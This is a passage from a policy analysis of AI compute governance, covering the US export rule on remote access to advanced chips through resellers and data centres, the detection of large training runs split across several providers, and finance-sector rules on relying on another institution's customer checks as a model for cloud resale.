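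Under section 744.24(e), a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will require one. According to Jones Day, the notice must also say that the company using or transferring the chips for that purpose must obtain the licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow the bureau's know-your-customer guidance. A data centre that has received this notice will find it hard to claim that it did not know about these requirements.

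### A duty that follows the chips

A sub-contracted data centre falls under section 744.24 even if its contract has no flow-down clause, which would require a party to impose stated duties on those it contracts with in turn. American export controls continue to apply to goods after the first sale, so the chips remain subject to US law when another company acquires or leases them.

The controls also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology. A foreign-made product can normally avoid the controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 removes this *de minimis* allowance, so chips assembled into a foreign-made server remain subject to the new control.

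The rule treats a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody moves the hardware, so it also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre begins giving restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence. The company holding the chips may therefore need a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. WilmerHale points out that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

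A sub-contracted operator therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its contract with the cloud provider never mentioned export controls. The contract still determines what the operator can find out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing agreements may not give suppliers and operators the information or protection they need. An operator could learn that a restricted company is using its machines but be obliged by its contract to keep them running.

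Even if the US government cannot collect a fine from a foreign operator, it can stop the operator from buying more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years. The bureau also said it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and other action against countries that tolerate evasion. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

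### The four companies and their chip supplier

Suppose the 10,000 GPUs in the running example are H100s in Japan. The operator is Japanese, the cloud provider is American, the reseller is in Singapore and the developer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The developer would have access to 158,320,000 TPP, about 13 times the threshold.

If the operator is buying some of the GPUs for this contract, the chip supplier must first obtain information about the operator's customer checks. The operator's only customer is the cloud provider, which is headquartered in the United States. Checks that cover only the cloud provider do not address indirect access, so the operator has to get information about it from the reseller, through the cloud provider. If the reseller names the developer's Chinese parent and that information reaches the supplier, the supplier needs a licence.

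If the reseller refuses to name its customer, the cloud provider cannot satisfy the operator, the operator cannot satisfy the supplier, and the presumption of knowledge applies. The supplier then needs a licence or other evidence to ship safely, even though it has no contract with the reseller and may never have heard of it. The cloud provider can prevent this by refusing to sell to resellers that will not name their large customers.

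Suppose the GPUs arrived a year earlier to serve Japanese customers, and the supplier needed no licence. The reseller's deal with the developer would change how the GPUs are used. The cloud provider owns some of them, while the operator owns the rest and runs them all. The rule mentions owners, operators and other parties making the transfer but doesn't rank them, so either company might need the licence. They can agree which one will apply for it, but that agreement would not by itself protect the other if no licence is granted.

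The reseller is the company most likely to know who owns the developer, but it has no hardware. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to those who possess the hardware or are responsible for it, which may leave the reseller out. But general export-control law also penalises causing or aiding a violation, so a reseller that lied about the developer's parent could still be liable.

If the developer fooled the reseller with convincing forged papers, the supplier and the operator may both lack knowledge, and their records of the checks would be their main defence. But a cloud provider that sees the developer's Chinese parent paying the bills or administering the account may have knowledge, because awareness of a high probability is enough. The reported cases of hidden users suggest that someone in the chain can often see such signs.

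The 2026 rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion high. A recipient with an American headquarters or ultimate parent is exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption does not affect section 744.24, so an American cloud provider in Malaysia must still find out who its resellers' customers are.

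### What the data-centre control leaves out

Data centres in the United States appear to be outside the rule. The regulation restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and Note 3 refers to a "foreign data center", although the bureau's introduction mentions data centres "wherever located". The National Law Review article concludes that the rule does not cover chips installed in the United States because they have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas through a reseller without triggering section 744.24, although other restrictions, such as sanctions on named companies, might apply. The unadopted 2024 proposal would have required someone to verify that customer.

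The rule also exempts computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems, which the bureau considers less of a security threat. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. It is hard to check from outside that a customer runs only recommender systems, since the same GPUs can rank products during the day and train a chatbot at night. The operator would have to take the customer's word, get access to its software or set technical limits on what the machines can run.

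A data centre that was already providing significant computing to restricted companies before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence it needs to continue. The licence must be granted by then, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if the bureau is slow. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

The penalty for missing the 90-day deadline is unclear. Under the rule, such data centres will "face future export restrictions", which may mean they lose access to new chips but are not fined for continuing the old service. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift or specifically define "significant" in this provision, although the bureau seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind. Morrison Foerster also find it unclear how the deadline interacts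 with the recommender exemption.

### The older control in section 744.23

The bureau also claims that an older regulation already covered part of this business. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded the previous year's chip restrictions. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from that revision, restricts exports of advanced chips to third countries when they are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained that the changes were meant to stop such companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

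In the 2026 rule, the bureau wrote that a chip is "for" a restricted company if that company buys it or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with primary meaning more than 50 percent of total computing. The bureau added that companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure, so it evidently regards the older control as applying to past deals.

The 50 percent test and the new threshold catch different arrangements:

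| H100s in the data centre | H100s a Chinese company rents | Share of computing | Aggregate TPP rented | Control that applies on the bureau's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Section 744.23 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 15.8 million | Section 744.24 |
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 158.3 million | Both |

The older control may also be harder to satisfy. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reported that the bureau at the time reviewed applications involving these companies under section 744.23 with a presumption of denial. If that policy still applies, a data centre whose main user is Chinese is less likely to get a licence than one whose Chinese customer uses a lot of computing but only a small share of the total.

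The bureau can reasonably argue from the word "for". When a company in Malaysia buys chips to fill a building for one Chinese tenant, it is fair to say it bought them for the tenant. The 50 percent test would limit the older control to customers that dominate a site.

But the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing, and the bureau had advised for years that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the advice now have to decide whether to report themselves for conduct they had good reason to think was lawful. The bureau's reading is a plausible rule for future sales but a weak basis for punishing companies over past ones.

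### The dispute over legal authority

The same advice is central to a wider dispute about section 744.24. In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau reaffirmed this position in 2014, and concludes that the new rule considerably narrows it but does not entirely overturn it.

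Opponents can argue that Congress gave the bureau power over exports, and that a customer who logs in to a computer in Japan has exported nothing. They can also cite the bureau's advocacy, reported by WilmerHale, for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access through cloud services. The bureau would have had less need for the bill if it already had this power. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it had not become law when the bureau issued its rule.

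The bureau calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls". On this view, the bureau is still regulating chips, and the customer's access is the end use that determines whether a shipment needs a licence. Export law has long restricted ordinary goods when the exporter knows they are going to a weapons programme, and nobody has supposed that this regulates the programme as a service. The 2009 opinion concerned providing computing, so it did not settle whether the bureau could block shipments of chips to a particular data centre. Support for the bill is also consistent with this position, because Congress could remove doubt or grant a broader power over remote access to any controlled technology.

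The bureau's argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier is exporting goods and the bureau can set conditions on their use. It is weaker for chips already installed abroad, because the bureau has to treat a new customer's login as a transfer of the hardware, even though the chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner. Its regulations give this reading some support, since they define a transfer within a country to include a change of end use. The demand that existing data centres obtain licences within 90 days is the hardest to defend, because both the hardware and its use may be the same as before the rule.

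A court may take some time to decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's work from most of the usual procedures for challenging agency rules, so the first test could come when a company contests a penalty. Meanwhile, a supplier that guesses wrong could lose its export privileges, so it has a strong reason to demand customer information from data centres even if it doubts the rule is valid.

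## Recognising a large training run spread over several providers

The November 2026 export rule is based on the customer's identity and the speed of its chips. A regulator who wants to know who is training the most capable AI models also needs to know how many operations the customer used in total, whether they went into training, and whether rentals from different companies served the same project. The last point is the hardest to establish, because a developer can buy from several providers that never compare records.

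### Counting chip-hours

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer checks on AI computing when Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme for them in 2023. They wanted full checks only on customers who used more than a set number of operations, initially about as many as were needed to train the leading models of the time. They cited an estimate that one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4, had cost $50 million to train, so full checks would have applied to only a few customers, all able to afford the paperwork.

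A provider would keep a running total for each customer from its billing records, with warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. The provider would collect the names of directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into companies that sublet it. It would report customers who matched a government's high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. It would also watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who had said it would only run a finished model.

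Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use far less computing than the threshold, a few use far more, and anyone who wants thousands of GPUs usually has to negotiate with a sales team. This is plausible for direct sales, but a cloud provider that sells 10,000 GPUs to a reseller can't tell from the order whether one developer or five hundred small firms will use them.

Billing records also overstate the size of a training run. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute use, including experiments and revisions, could be two to four times the amount used for the training itself. A customer billed for 10^26 operations may have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25.

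### What each company can observe

In 2024, Heim and colleagues described two ways for a provider to estimate how much computing a customer used. The provider can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed rate of use, or take readings from the hardware, such as power draw and counters on the chips. Either figure is an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have run several.

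To tell training from other work, the provider can look for the usual signs of a large run, such as tens of thousands of chips in steady use, regular exchanges between machines and little traffic with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and found that they often already collect such data to improve their services.

When a developer rents through a reseller, as in the running example, this evidence is divided among four companies:

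| Evidence | Developer | Reseller | Cloud provider | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the end user | Knows it | Learns it from its own checks | Knows the reseller, may see login addresses | Usually has none |
| Billing and chip-hours | Has invoices from every supplier | Knows what it sold the developer | Knows what it sold the reseller | Knows which machines it leased out |
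| Network traffic | Knows what its software sends | Usually sees little | Sees traffic between machines and to outside addresses | Sees traffic on any links it runs |
| Power and chip use | Can measure its own jobs | Sees what the cloud provider shares | Can measure both | Can measure power, and chip use if it manages the machines |
| Code, data and model | Has all of them | Has none | Cannot normally inspect them | Cannot normally inspect them |
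| Other suppliers in the same run | Knows them | Knows only those it uses itself | May see traffic to them | Usually has no information |

How much each provider can see depends on the contracts. A reseller that supplies its own management software may see chip use that a sales agent would not, and an operator that only houses machines sees less than one that runs them.

Software can help classify workloads, but even a low error rate can make most of its alarms false. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that commercial data centres are more varied and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are reportable, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of the reportable jobs and 5 percent of the rest. It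 flags nine or ten reportable jobs and about fifty others, so roughly five in six alarms are false.

Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers collect declarations from customers and investigate doubtful cases before reporting anyone. In the running example, the cloud provider would have to question the developer through the reseller.

Confidential computing may make a more precise check possible. The chip isolates a customer's code and data from the company running the machine, but the same hardware can produce a signed statement about the job, for example that it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Developers have yet to prove this kind of check in commercial use, and until they do, confidential computing mainly limits what providers can see.

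### A run of 10^26 operations, split three ways

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million GPU-days

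On 30,000 chips, that is about 96.5 days.

If the developer rents 10,000 H100s from each of three providers, each provider bills for about 965,000 GPU-days, or 3.3 × 10^25 operations. No provider sees 10^26 operations or reaches even the 50 percent warning in Egan and Heim's scheme. The running example's rental of 10,000 GPUs for ninety days amounts to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so it could be one part of such a run.

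The developer could also divide the run by time, renting 30,000 chips from one provider for 32 days, then moving the partly trained model to the second provider and later to the third. Each provider would still supply a third of the operations, but at three times the rate it would if the developer rented from all three at once. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate as well as the total for this reason. A trigger of 10^19 operations a second would catch this developer, who uses 1.2 × 10^19 at each provider in turn. It would miss a developer who rents from all three at once and uses 4 × 10^18 at each.

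These results depend heavily on the assumed speed. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, which is 5.4 million GPU-days. At the peak speed used here, the same run would need 3.4 million GPU-days at that utilisation, so they probably assumed a lower peak. A provider that assumed its chips always ran at peak speed would count 10^26 operations after 1.2 million GPU-days, or 39 days on 30,000 chips. A law with a threshold in operations therefore needs to specify how to convert chip-hours into operations, or honest providers will report different amounts for identical rentals.

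Who can detect the split depends on where in the chain it occurs. If the developer buys all three parts from one reseller that uses three cloud providers, the reseller can work out the total compute from its invoices. If the developer uses three resellers that all buy from one cloud provider, the cloud provider sees three customers, but its network records may show their machines working together. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a run spread over one provider's data centres. If the three resellers buy from three different cloud providers, only the developer knows the total.

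### How practical splitting is

Splitting a run used to be technically difficult because the chips training a model constantly exchange data over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how this is changing. Each site can train its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites combine their results at intervals. Newer methods reduce this communication, often by as much as a factor of 500.

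Large developers already train across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Start-ups have used GPUs on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, to train models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models scored below others of similar size, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the best conventional training.

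In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up a terabyte, and sending one copy every 38 minutes would require an average of 3.5 gigabits a second. A cloud provider might notice regular transfers of that size to an address at another provider. But Kryś and colleagues think that customers could probably disguise the pattern, for example by delaying the exchanges, and that detection will be hard unless providers share information.

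Heim and colleagues had been more optimistic about deterrence. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few companies can supply that much computing. The argument works for a run of 10^27 operations under a threshold of 10^26, but a run slightly above the threshold needs only two providers. Resellers also weaken the argument, because a developer can open accounts with a dozen of them without having to find that many hardware owners.

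Some critics think this approach will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's view that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. The paper accepts that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues instead that regulators should design rules to detect and prevent illicit distributed runs.

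Mueller's objection is stronger against searching for large buildings than against counting chip-hours. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how developers can use computing but do not reduce the amount they need. In the example, the developer still has to pay for about 69 million GPU-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 each, and the invoices are in different companies' files.

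### Proposed section 7.308

The 2024 US proposal dealt with large training runs in section 7.308, separately from its rules on identifying customers and resellers. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, a US IaaS provider would have to report any transaction it knew of "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. As elsewhere in the draft, a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

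The duty to report could also arise after the work had begun. In one of the proposal's examples of a reportable case, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer, and changes during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. In another, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits, which it has reason to believe the developer will use for such a model.

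The draft set no threshold in operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as AI developed. BSA, a software industry group, asked for reports only when a foreign customer used a very large, defined amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations. Providers could have measured that, whereas a test based on capabilities is much harder to apply for a company that can't see the model. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that compliance could involve customers' training data as well as their computing use.

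The report would contain:

- the customer's name, address and beneficial owners, its means of payment and contact details, and the internet addresses from which it used the account;
- the estimated number of operations in the run and its expected start and end dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of chip;
- the measures protecting the trained model from theft, and any security incidents in the previous four years that exposed model weights or source code or did other major damage.

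A US provider would have to report a transaction within 15 calendar days of when it occurred or when the provider learned of it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If Commerce asked for more information, the provider would have 15 days to reply.

The two deadlines for a reseller's report can conflict. Suppose a developer signs with a Singapore reseller on 1 March, and the reseller first learns on 26 March that the developer plans a reportable training run. If the reseller's 15 days start from that discovery, it has until 10 April to tell the US provider. But the provider's deadline, 30 days after the transaction, is 31 March, so the provider could miss it even if the reseller reports on time.

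If the provider found evidence that a reseller was not complying, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for written proof of compliance or a remedy. If the failure continued, it would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. The data-centre operator would have fewer duties. In another of the proposal's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's data centre, and the American company is responsible for the report.

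Section 7.308 had no rule for a provider that supplied only part of a run. If the provider knew that its 10,000 GPUs were part of a reportable run, it would probably have to report, because the rental could result in the model's training. If it saw only its own third, it might not know this. The list of required information also left out the customer's other suppliers, so even if all three providers reported, Commerce would have to work out that the reports described one run.

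### California's cluster duties and rules for developers

Section 7.308 covered only foreign customers. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered American customers too. The bill put most of its duties on AI developers, but it also had rules for anyone operating a "computing cluster". It defined this as a group of machines connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second.

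The operator's duties would apply when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have to repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

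The capacity test would have left out some sites that could support a very large run. Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or about half as many at their faster 8-bit speed. A site with 30,000 H100s would fall outside the definition at either speed, but a customer could use it to complete a run of 10^26 operations in just over three months.

The bill would have covered an operator with 150,000 H100s, but that operator would have had trouble judging a customer who rented 10,000 of them. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 289 days, and the bill set no period for deciding whether a customer had enough computing power. It also had no separate rules for resellers, so a cloud provider could have argued that it only had to assess the reseller. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

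That month the Bureau of Industry and Security also proposed that companies report on themselves. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would apply to US persons who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations or had a large computing cluster. Mayer Brown (2024) reported that the bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Training runs have grown since then, so the number would probably be higher now.

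The EU AI Act also puts its duties on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that such models must undergo safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Act places these duties on the model's "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A cloud company that only rents out the GPUs is not a provider in this sense.

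| | Proposed section 7.308 | SB 1047 cluster duties | September 2024 US proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US IaaS provider | Cluster operator | US developer or cluster owner | Developer of the model |
| Whose training it covers | Foreign customers' | Any customer's | The reporting company's own | The developer's own |
| Computing threshold | Left to later rules | Enough to train a covered model, generally above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations for a training run | Above 10^25 operations |
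| Status | Not adopted | Vetoed | Apparently not adopted | In force |

No jurisdiction appears to require compute providers to verify customers specifically because they are training large models. The 2026 US export rule comes closest, but its requirements depend on where customers have their headquarters and how much capacity they can use. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, puts duties on developers but has no rules for cluster operators.

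In the three-way split, each provider supplies more than three times the EU threshold but has no duty to report it under the Act. The developer must add up all its training compute and notify the European Commission. This puts the duty on the one company that knows the total, but the Commission has no automatic second source if the developer reports too little. Reports from compute providers could serve as one.

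### Adding the parts together

An authority can add up a split run only if providers report customers who are still below the threshold. Suppose the run takes C operations and providers report every customer who uses more than r. The developer can avoid all reports by dividing the run among at least C ÷ r accounts. To hide a run slightly larger than 10^26 operations, the developer needs two accounts if providers report only customers above 10^26, and eleven if they report customers above 10^25.

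A lower reporting threshold covers more customers who are not training the largest models. Under the earlier assumptions, 10^25 operations take about 289,000 GPU-days, or 3,200 H100s for ninety days. At $2 per GPU-hour this costs about $14 million, which many AI companies and some research institutes can afford. A company that rented this much compute only to run finished models would also appear in the reports.

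The providers would need a shared customer identifier. Names are unreliable because companies spell them differently or buy through subsidiaries, so the identifier would have to link companies under common ownership. Financial firms already use a shared 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, to recognise companies. A developer could still avoid being recognised by setting up a seemingly unrelated shell company for each rental, unless someone discovered the common owner.

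A customer with several rentals might be training unrelated models, so adding up the rentals would not prove that they served one project. The authority would have to ask the customer what each rental was for, then compare the answers with the rental dates, network records and the size of any model the customer later released.

When a reseller has the customer's name and the cloud provider has the record of chip-hours, a code could link the two. The authority would give a code to each large developer, which would show it to its reseller to attach to the order. The cloud provider would then report chip-hours under the code without learning who the customer was, and the reseller would keep its customer list private. The reseller would still have to check that the code belonged to the developer using it.

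The reports would also need a contract reference to prevent double counting. If the reseller and the cloud provider both reported the same third of the run, the authority would count 6.7 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.3 × 10^25.

A central register would hold valuable commercial information. Competitors could use a sudden increase in a developer's computing to guess when its next model was due, and foreign intelligence services would have a reason to break in. Customers abroad might avoid providers that report to another government. Heim and colleagues suggest reducing these risks by letting providers keep most records themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But a provider that sees only a third of a run, and sees nothing unusual in it, would have no grounds for suspicion, so detecting split runs requires some routine reporting.

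Lu thinks the US Constitution probably allows the government to require providers to report objective measures, such as processing power and training time. She thinks it would be much harder to justify making them disclose encrypted data or build tools to decrypt it, because this could be an unreasonable search of the customer or compelled speech by the provider. Adding up the compute used in a training run split over several providers requires only the objective measures.

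Providers could instead compare records directly, but they are competitors, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what they share. They note that the antitrust authorities accepted well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats in 2014, and recommend similar guidance for computing. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two cloud providers could use it to find out that they have the same customer, but if that customer bought through a different reseller at each provider, the lists would contain the resellers and have no entry in common.

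Reports from compute providers would also omit any computing a developer does on its own hardware. If the developer in the example owned 20,000 of its 30,000 GPUs and rented the rest, outside providers could report only a third of the run. The authority would need the developer to report the use of its own machines, and would have less independent evidence to check those figures. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem when a developer and its cloud provider are close partners, because both profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

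## How finance and domain registration delegate customer checks

In finance and domain registration, one company often verifies a customer's identity for another. The rules in these fields suggest which parts of a customer check a cloud provider could leave to a reseller, and what it would need from the reseller in return.

### Relying on another institution's check

FATF Recommendation 17 lets each country decide whether a bank may rely on another firm's customer checks, for example when a securities firm introduces a corporate client it has already checked. Where a country allows this, the bank may accept the firm's work on who the client is, who its beneficial owners are, and why it wants the account. The bank must still monitor the account itself.

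A third party qualifies only if an authority supervises or monitors how it checks customers and keeps records. It must also be a financial institution or another business with anti-money-laundering duties, such as a casino, estate agent or law firm. Countries should consider the level of risk in each place when deciding where third parties may be based.

The bank must immediately obtain information about the client's identity, owners and purpose. It can leave copies of passports and company papers with the firm if it has taken adequate steps to satisfy itself that the firm will supply them on request without delay. The bank therefore avoids the work of checking but always learns who the client is.

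The conditions are looser within a financial group. An authority that supervises the group's common program may accept it in place of separate assurances about documents and supervision.

A contractor that checks customers for a bank follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control. A software company with no financial supervisor can therefore check passports as the bank's contractor, but FATF's standards do not let the bank rely on it as a third party.

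### The American rule and the European regulation

The US rule on identifying bank customers, section 1020.220 in the eCFR, sets much the same conditions for relying on another institution as the US rule on checking owners. Both require that institution to have a federal regulator and provide an annual certificate. The institution must also have an anti-money-laundering program, and the customer must have, or be opening, an account or similar formal relationship with it. A bank in Singapore with excellent controls would not qualify unless a US federal regulator also oversaw it.

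The other institution certifies each year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and that it, or its agent, will carry out the agreed parts of the relying bank's identification program. Both institutions therefore work to the relying bank's standard. The American rule, unlike FATF's, does not make access to the underlying documents a condition of reliance.

When the U.S. Treasury and the bank regulators published the final rule in 2003, they explained that a bank is not responsible for the other institution's failure if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the contract and certifications. The wording of the rule itself does not include this protection. A bank that cannot show both remains responsible for applying its own program.

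Suppose a broker accepts a forged passport and a bank relies on the broker's check. The bank has a good defence if it holds a current certificate and had no reason to doubt the broker, but a poor one if the certificate lapsed last year or the bank had already found several forgeries in the broker's files.

American examiners assess banks' identification programs with a manual that includes FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021). A bank may have an agent verify a customer's identity, such as a car dealer checking someone who is taking out a car loan, but the bank remains responsible if the agent does not follow its program.

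The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation (2024/1624) applies from 10 July 2027. It lets institutions rely on customer checks by institutions outside the EU if those institutions apply equivalent requirements and are adequately supervised. It generally forbids reliance on institutions in countries the EU has identified as high-risk, with an exception for a European institution's own branches and subsidiaries there. Unlike the American rule, it keeps a European bank responsible even when its agreement and records are in order.

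| | FATF | US bank rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose check the bank may use | A supervised institution's | A federally regulated institution's | A supervised institution's, inside or outside the EU |
| Parts of the check | Identity, owners and purpose | Any part of the bank's identification program | Identity, owners and purpose |
| Customer information | Immediately | No stated condition | Within five working days |
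| Copies of documents | On request, without delay | No stated condition | On request, within five working days |
| Contract | No stated condition | Yes, with annual certification | Yes |
| Who is responsible | The relying institution | The bank, unless it met the conditions | The relying institution |

The EU regulation is more flexible about who may act as a contractor, but it limits what a contractor may do. A bank must notify its supervisor before the contractor starts work, make sure the contractor is qualified, sign a written agreement and check the work regularly. Any subcontractor must also follow the bank's policies. The bank is fully liable for what its contractors do or fail to do, and must be able to show its supervisor that it understands why they use their methods.

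The regulation also lists six tasks that a bank may not outsource:

- proposing and approving its assessment of the risks across its business;
- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls;
- deciding a customer's risk profile;
- deciding whether to accept a customer or carry out a one-off transaction;
- reporting suspicious activity, and certain large transactions, to the authorities;
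- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious activity.

There are narrow exceptions. For example, a company in the same group and the same EU country may file the reports, and some investment funds may delegate decisions about customers if their supervisor approves.

The bank can therefore have a contractor gather the facts, but must make the judgments itself. If a similar rule applied to computing, a reseller could collect the developer's ownership papers for the cloud provider, but the provider would have to decide whether to accept the developer, and the reseller could not close the sale until it did. This arrangement would suit a sales agent better than a reseller that signs contracts in its own name.

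The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on outsourcing and reliance. The EU's anti-money laundering regulation starts to apply that same day, so firms may have little time to absorb the guidelines. Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)* lists guidelines on firms' internal policies as due earlier, by 10 July 2026.

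As of 20 July 2026, the eCFR showed no changes to the American identification rule since 2020. In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed changes to the separate rule on beneficial owners. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would write into the rule a current FinCEN exemption that spares banks from collecting owners' details again each time an existing corporate customer opens another account. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risks justify it, and would stop them accepting a taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number. It would not change the conditions for relying on another institution's identity checks. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

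### Checking the bank but not its customers

In correspondent banking, one bank checks another bank's controls without vetting each of that bank's customers. Suppose a Peruvian bank (the respondent) keeps a euro account at a German bank (the correspondent) and uses it to make payments in Europe for its own customers. The German bank's customer is the Peruvian bank, much as a cloud provider's customer is the reseller.

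Under Article 36 of the EU regulation, the German bank must carry out the usual checks on the Peruvian bank. It must also learn enough to understand the Peruvian bank's business fully, use public information to judge its reputation and the quality of its supervision, and assess its anti-money-laundering controls. Senior managers must approve the relationship, and the German bank must document which bank is responsible for what.

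The German bank has further duties if the Peruvian bank's customers can use the account directly, an arrangement called a payable-through account. It must be satisfied that the Peruvian bank has verified those customers, continues to monitor them, and can supply information about them on request.

Payable-through accounts are the closest banking parallel to compute resale, because the developer often logs in directly to the cloud provider's machines. A similar rule for computing would require the cloud provider to satisfy itself that the reseller had checked the developer, and to have access to the results. The 2024 US proposal did not give cloud providers that access. The 2026 export rule partly resembles correspondent banking, since a chip supplier must collect information about a data centre's own customer checks.

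The EU regulation takes a similar approach to virtual IBANs, account numbers that redirect payments to another account, sometimes at a different bank. The institution that issues the number must identify whoever uses it. The bank holding the underlying account need not repeat that check, but it must be able to get the user's identity from the issuer within five working days of asking.

Correspondent banking depends heavily on the respondent bank's supervisor. A German correspondent bank can read a Peruvian respondent's procedures, but Peruvian inspectors can open the respondent's customer files and check whether staff follow those procedures.

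The EU regulation also covers cases where this supervision fails. If European supervisors agree that a foreign bank has serious weaknesses, AMLA can issue a recommendation about the bank after giving the foreign supervisor two months to respond. European banks must then refuse new relationships with that bank and end existing ones, unless they conclude that its safeguards and their own adequately reduce the risk. A similar authority with doubts about a compute reseller would usually have no foreign supervisor to consult.

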